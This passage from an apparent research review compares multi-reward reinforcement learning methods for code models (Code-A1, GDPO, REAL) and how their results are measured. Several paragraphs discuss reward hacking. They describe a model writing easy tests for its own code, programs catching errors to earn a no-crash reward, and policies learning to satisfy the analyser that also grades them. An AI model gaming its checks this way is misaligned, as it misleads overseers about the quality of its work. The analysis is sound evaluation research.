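3. A reference solution checks the tests. Tests that crash it or repeat earlier ones drop out, and the reference answer replaces any wrong expected answer.
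4. The programs run on the new tests and on stored tests that earlier programs failed.

The code model's reward is the average of its pass rates on new tests and on tests stored in what Wang and colleagues call the Mistake Book. A program that passes every new test but only half of the stored ones earns 0.75, so the model loses reward if it repeats an old mistake. This protection is limited because a test leaves the Mistake Book once the current programs pass it. If the bug returns later, the test model has to find it again.

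The test model has two conflicting rewards of its own, one for valid tests and one for tests that the program fails. It wrote trivial tests when rewarded only for validity. Training was unstable with only the second reward, and the model's combined score for validity and bug-finding was 3.9, compared with 7.1 when both rewards had equal weight. The program and the tests also need separate models, because a single model that writes both can raise its own reward by writing easy tests.

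In one example, a program that finds three numbers adding up to zero passed all the human-written tests but returned the same triplet more than once. The test model learned to expose this with lists containing repeated numbers, such as −2, 1, 1, 1, 1.

Across three programming benchmarks, the code models passed slightly more often than models trained on fixed, human-written tests, by 0.7 points at 1.5B parameters, 1.0 at 3B and 0.4 at 7B. Removing the Mistake Book, which replays past failures, lowered the 1.5B model's average from 56.9% to 55.8%, below the 56.2% it reached with fixed tests. Hiding the program from the test model lowered the average to 55.0%. Most of the benefit therefore depends on replaying past failures and letting the test model see the program.

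Code-A1 rewards correct handling of unusual inputs, which is one form of robustness, but it does not reward security or maintainability. Its tests would not detect an injection flaw unless the flaw changed the program's output. It also needs a correct reference solution for every problem. However, a stub that returns a constant can pass three fixed tests but is unlikely to pass tests written to break it, so adversarial tests could provide a more reliable primary reward, whether that reward is added to the others or used to gate them.

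### Adding a reward for programs that don't crash

Liu and colleagues tested what a third reward does in their coding experiment with GDPO, the method that normalises each term separately. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B for 400 steps on 24,000 programming problems. The first two rewards were the share of test cases passed and a length reward gated on passing every test. The third was 1 for a program with no compilation or runtime errors. Averaged over the four test sets, the results were:

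| Training | Test cases passed | Responses over the limit | Programs with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 37.5% | 79.4% | 34.8% |
| GRPO, two rewards | 60.9% | 12.3% | 21.0% |
| GRPO, three rewards | 61.9% | 15.5% | 14.2% |
| GDPO, two rewards | 63.4% | 12.1% | 19.6% |
| GDPO, three rewards | 62.0% | 12.1% | 12.8% |

The third reward cut errors on all four test sets with both methods. With GDPO, it also lowered the share of test cases passed on all four sets, by 0.2 to 3.3 points. Some programs that would have crashed must now be running and giving wrong answers. They may catch their errors and return a default value, which would earn the new reward without solving the problem, but the scores would look the same if the programs were making ordinary mistakes.

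GDPO's normalisation may explain why it lost accuracy when a third reward was added and GRPO did not. It gives every reward equal influence, so adding a third reduces the influence of the first two. If the rewards were uncorrelated, the correlation between the pass reward and the advantage would fall from 0.71 to 0.58. Under GRPO, the error reward partly duplicates the pass reward, since a program that crashes on every input also fails every test. With two rewards, GDPO's test-case pass rate was 2.5 points higher than GRPO's, but with three the two methods were level. Liu and colleagues still consider GDPO better with three rewards because it produced fewer errors and fewer overlong responses.

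### When the training tool also grades the result

Yao and colleagues grade code quality with the same analyser that gave the reward. The 100% clean rate on SafeSQL therefore shows that the policy learned to write code that passes the analyser. The programs may also be safe, since parameterised queries do prevent injection, but the score alone doesn't show that they are.

One comparison in REAL depends heavily on the use of the analyser for grading. Yao and colleagues trained a second set of models with security unit tests as the quality reward. On SecCodePLT+, the 7B model trained this way had a clean rate of 47.0%, compared with 82.9% for the model trained on the analyser. Only the latter had been trained on the analyser that graded them both. A fairer comparison would also grade both models with the security tests. The analyser-trained model also passed more functional tests, 75.6% compared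 with 63.4%, and that advantage does not depend on the analyser's grading.

The supervised baseline raises another doubt about REAL's gain. It was trained on the dataset's own secure solutions, yet at all three model sizes the analyser passed only about 51% of its programs, although 87% to 89% of them worked. Yao and colleagues designed the analyser to miss as little as possible, even if that meant more false alarms. It may reject many acceptable programs, including some of the dataset's own solutions. If so, part of REAL's gain comes from learning to avoid false alarms.

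Security tools also give conflicting results. In studies that Kadam reviews, Bandit flagged 28% to 46% of a set of generated programs, while CodeQL, another scanner, flagged 9% to 17% of the same set. In a separate test, CodeQL found only 27 of 120 confirmed Java vulnerabilities. A policy that has learned to avoid one tool's warnings may still write code that another tool would flag or an attacker could exploit.

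Measures of readability are also weak. On one benchmark, language models' readability scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python. The type checker in REAL provides a more precise but narrower measure, because a program with complete type annotations can still be hard to understand.

Kadam also re-ran published techniques for improving generated code and compared them with best-of-n sampling, which generates several programs and keeps the highest-ranked one. With equal computing budgets, fine-tuned models and a loop that revises code after analyser feedback clearly beat best-of-n only on the number of issues found by their own analysers. A language-model judge rated the feedback loop's code lower for every model. In a larger comparison of 66 techniques, one clearly beat best-of-n on its main target, about as many as expected by chance, and 22 did worse.

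Most of those techniques do not use reinforcement learning with several rewards, so the comparison is indirect evidence about REAL or SecCoderX. The review is also a single-author preprint. A language model screened the studies and extracted the data, and a second human coder disagreed with about 21% of its judgements on whether an outcome improved or worsened. Errors at that rate would not change the general pattern, and the re-run experiments do not depend on those judgements.

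### All four properties in one policy

None of these five training methods rewards correctness, quality, robustness and security together. REAL comes closest, but it trains for security and for maintainability in separate runs on separate datasets, so no model had to balance the two. Its programs might be secure or well typed but not both. Kadam found that only 70 of the 628 studies measured any quality other than the one they were trying to improve, and nearly three in ten reported improvements came without a measurement of correctness.

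Learned reward models could supply the missing scores. Paul and colleagues trained theirs on more than 350,000 pairs of programs to judge correctness, speed, memory use, readability and maintainability, and security. They note that post-training has largely avoided the properties other than correctness, partly because optimising several objectives is difficult. The same models could instead be used as a separate check on a policy trained with analysers. Using them for both purposes would bring back the problem of evaluating a policy with the tool that trained it.

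All four properties also need to be measured on the same programs, because separate pass rates don't show how many programs have all four. If 80% of a model's programs pass on each property, between 20% and 80% could pass on all four. In REAL's tests-only run on SecCodePLT+, the 7B model passed the tests on 78% of problems and the analyser on 35%, and 29% of its programs passed both.
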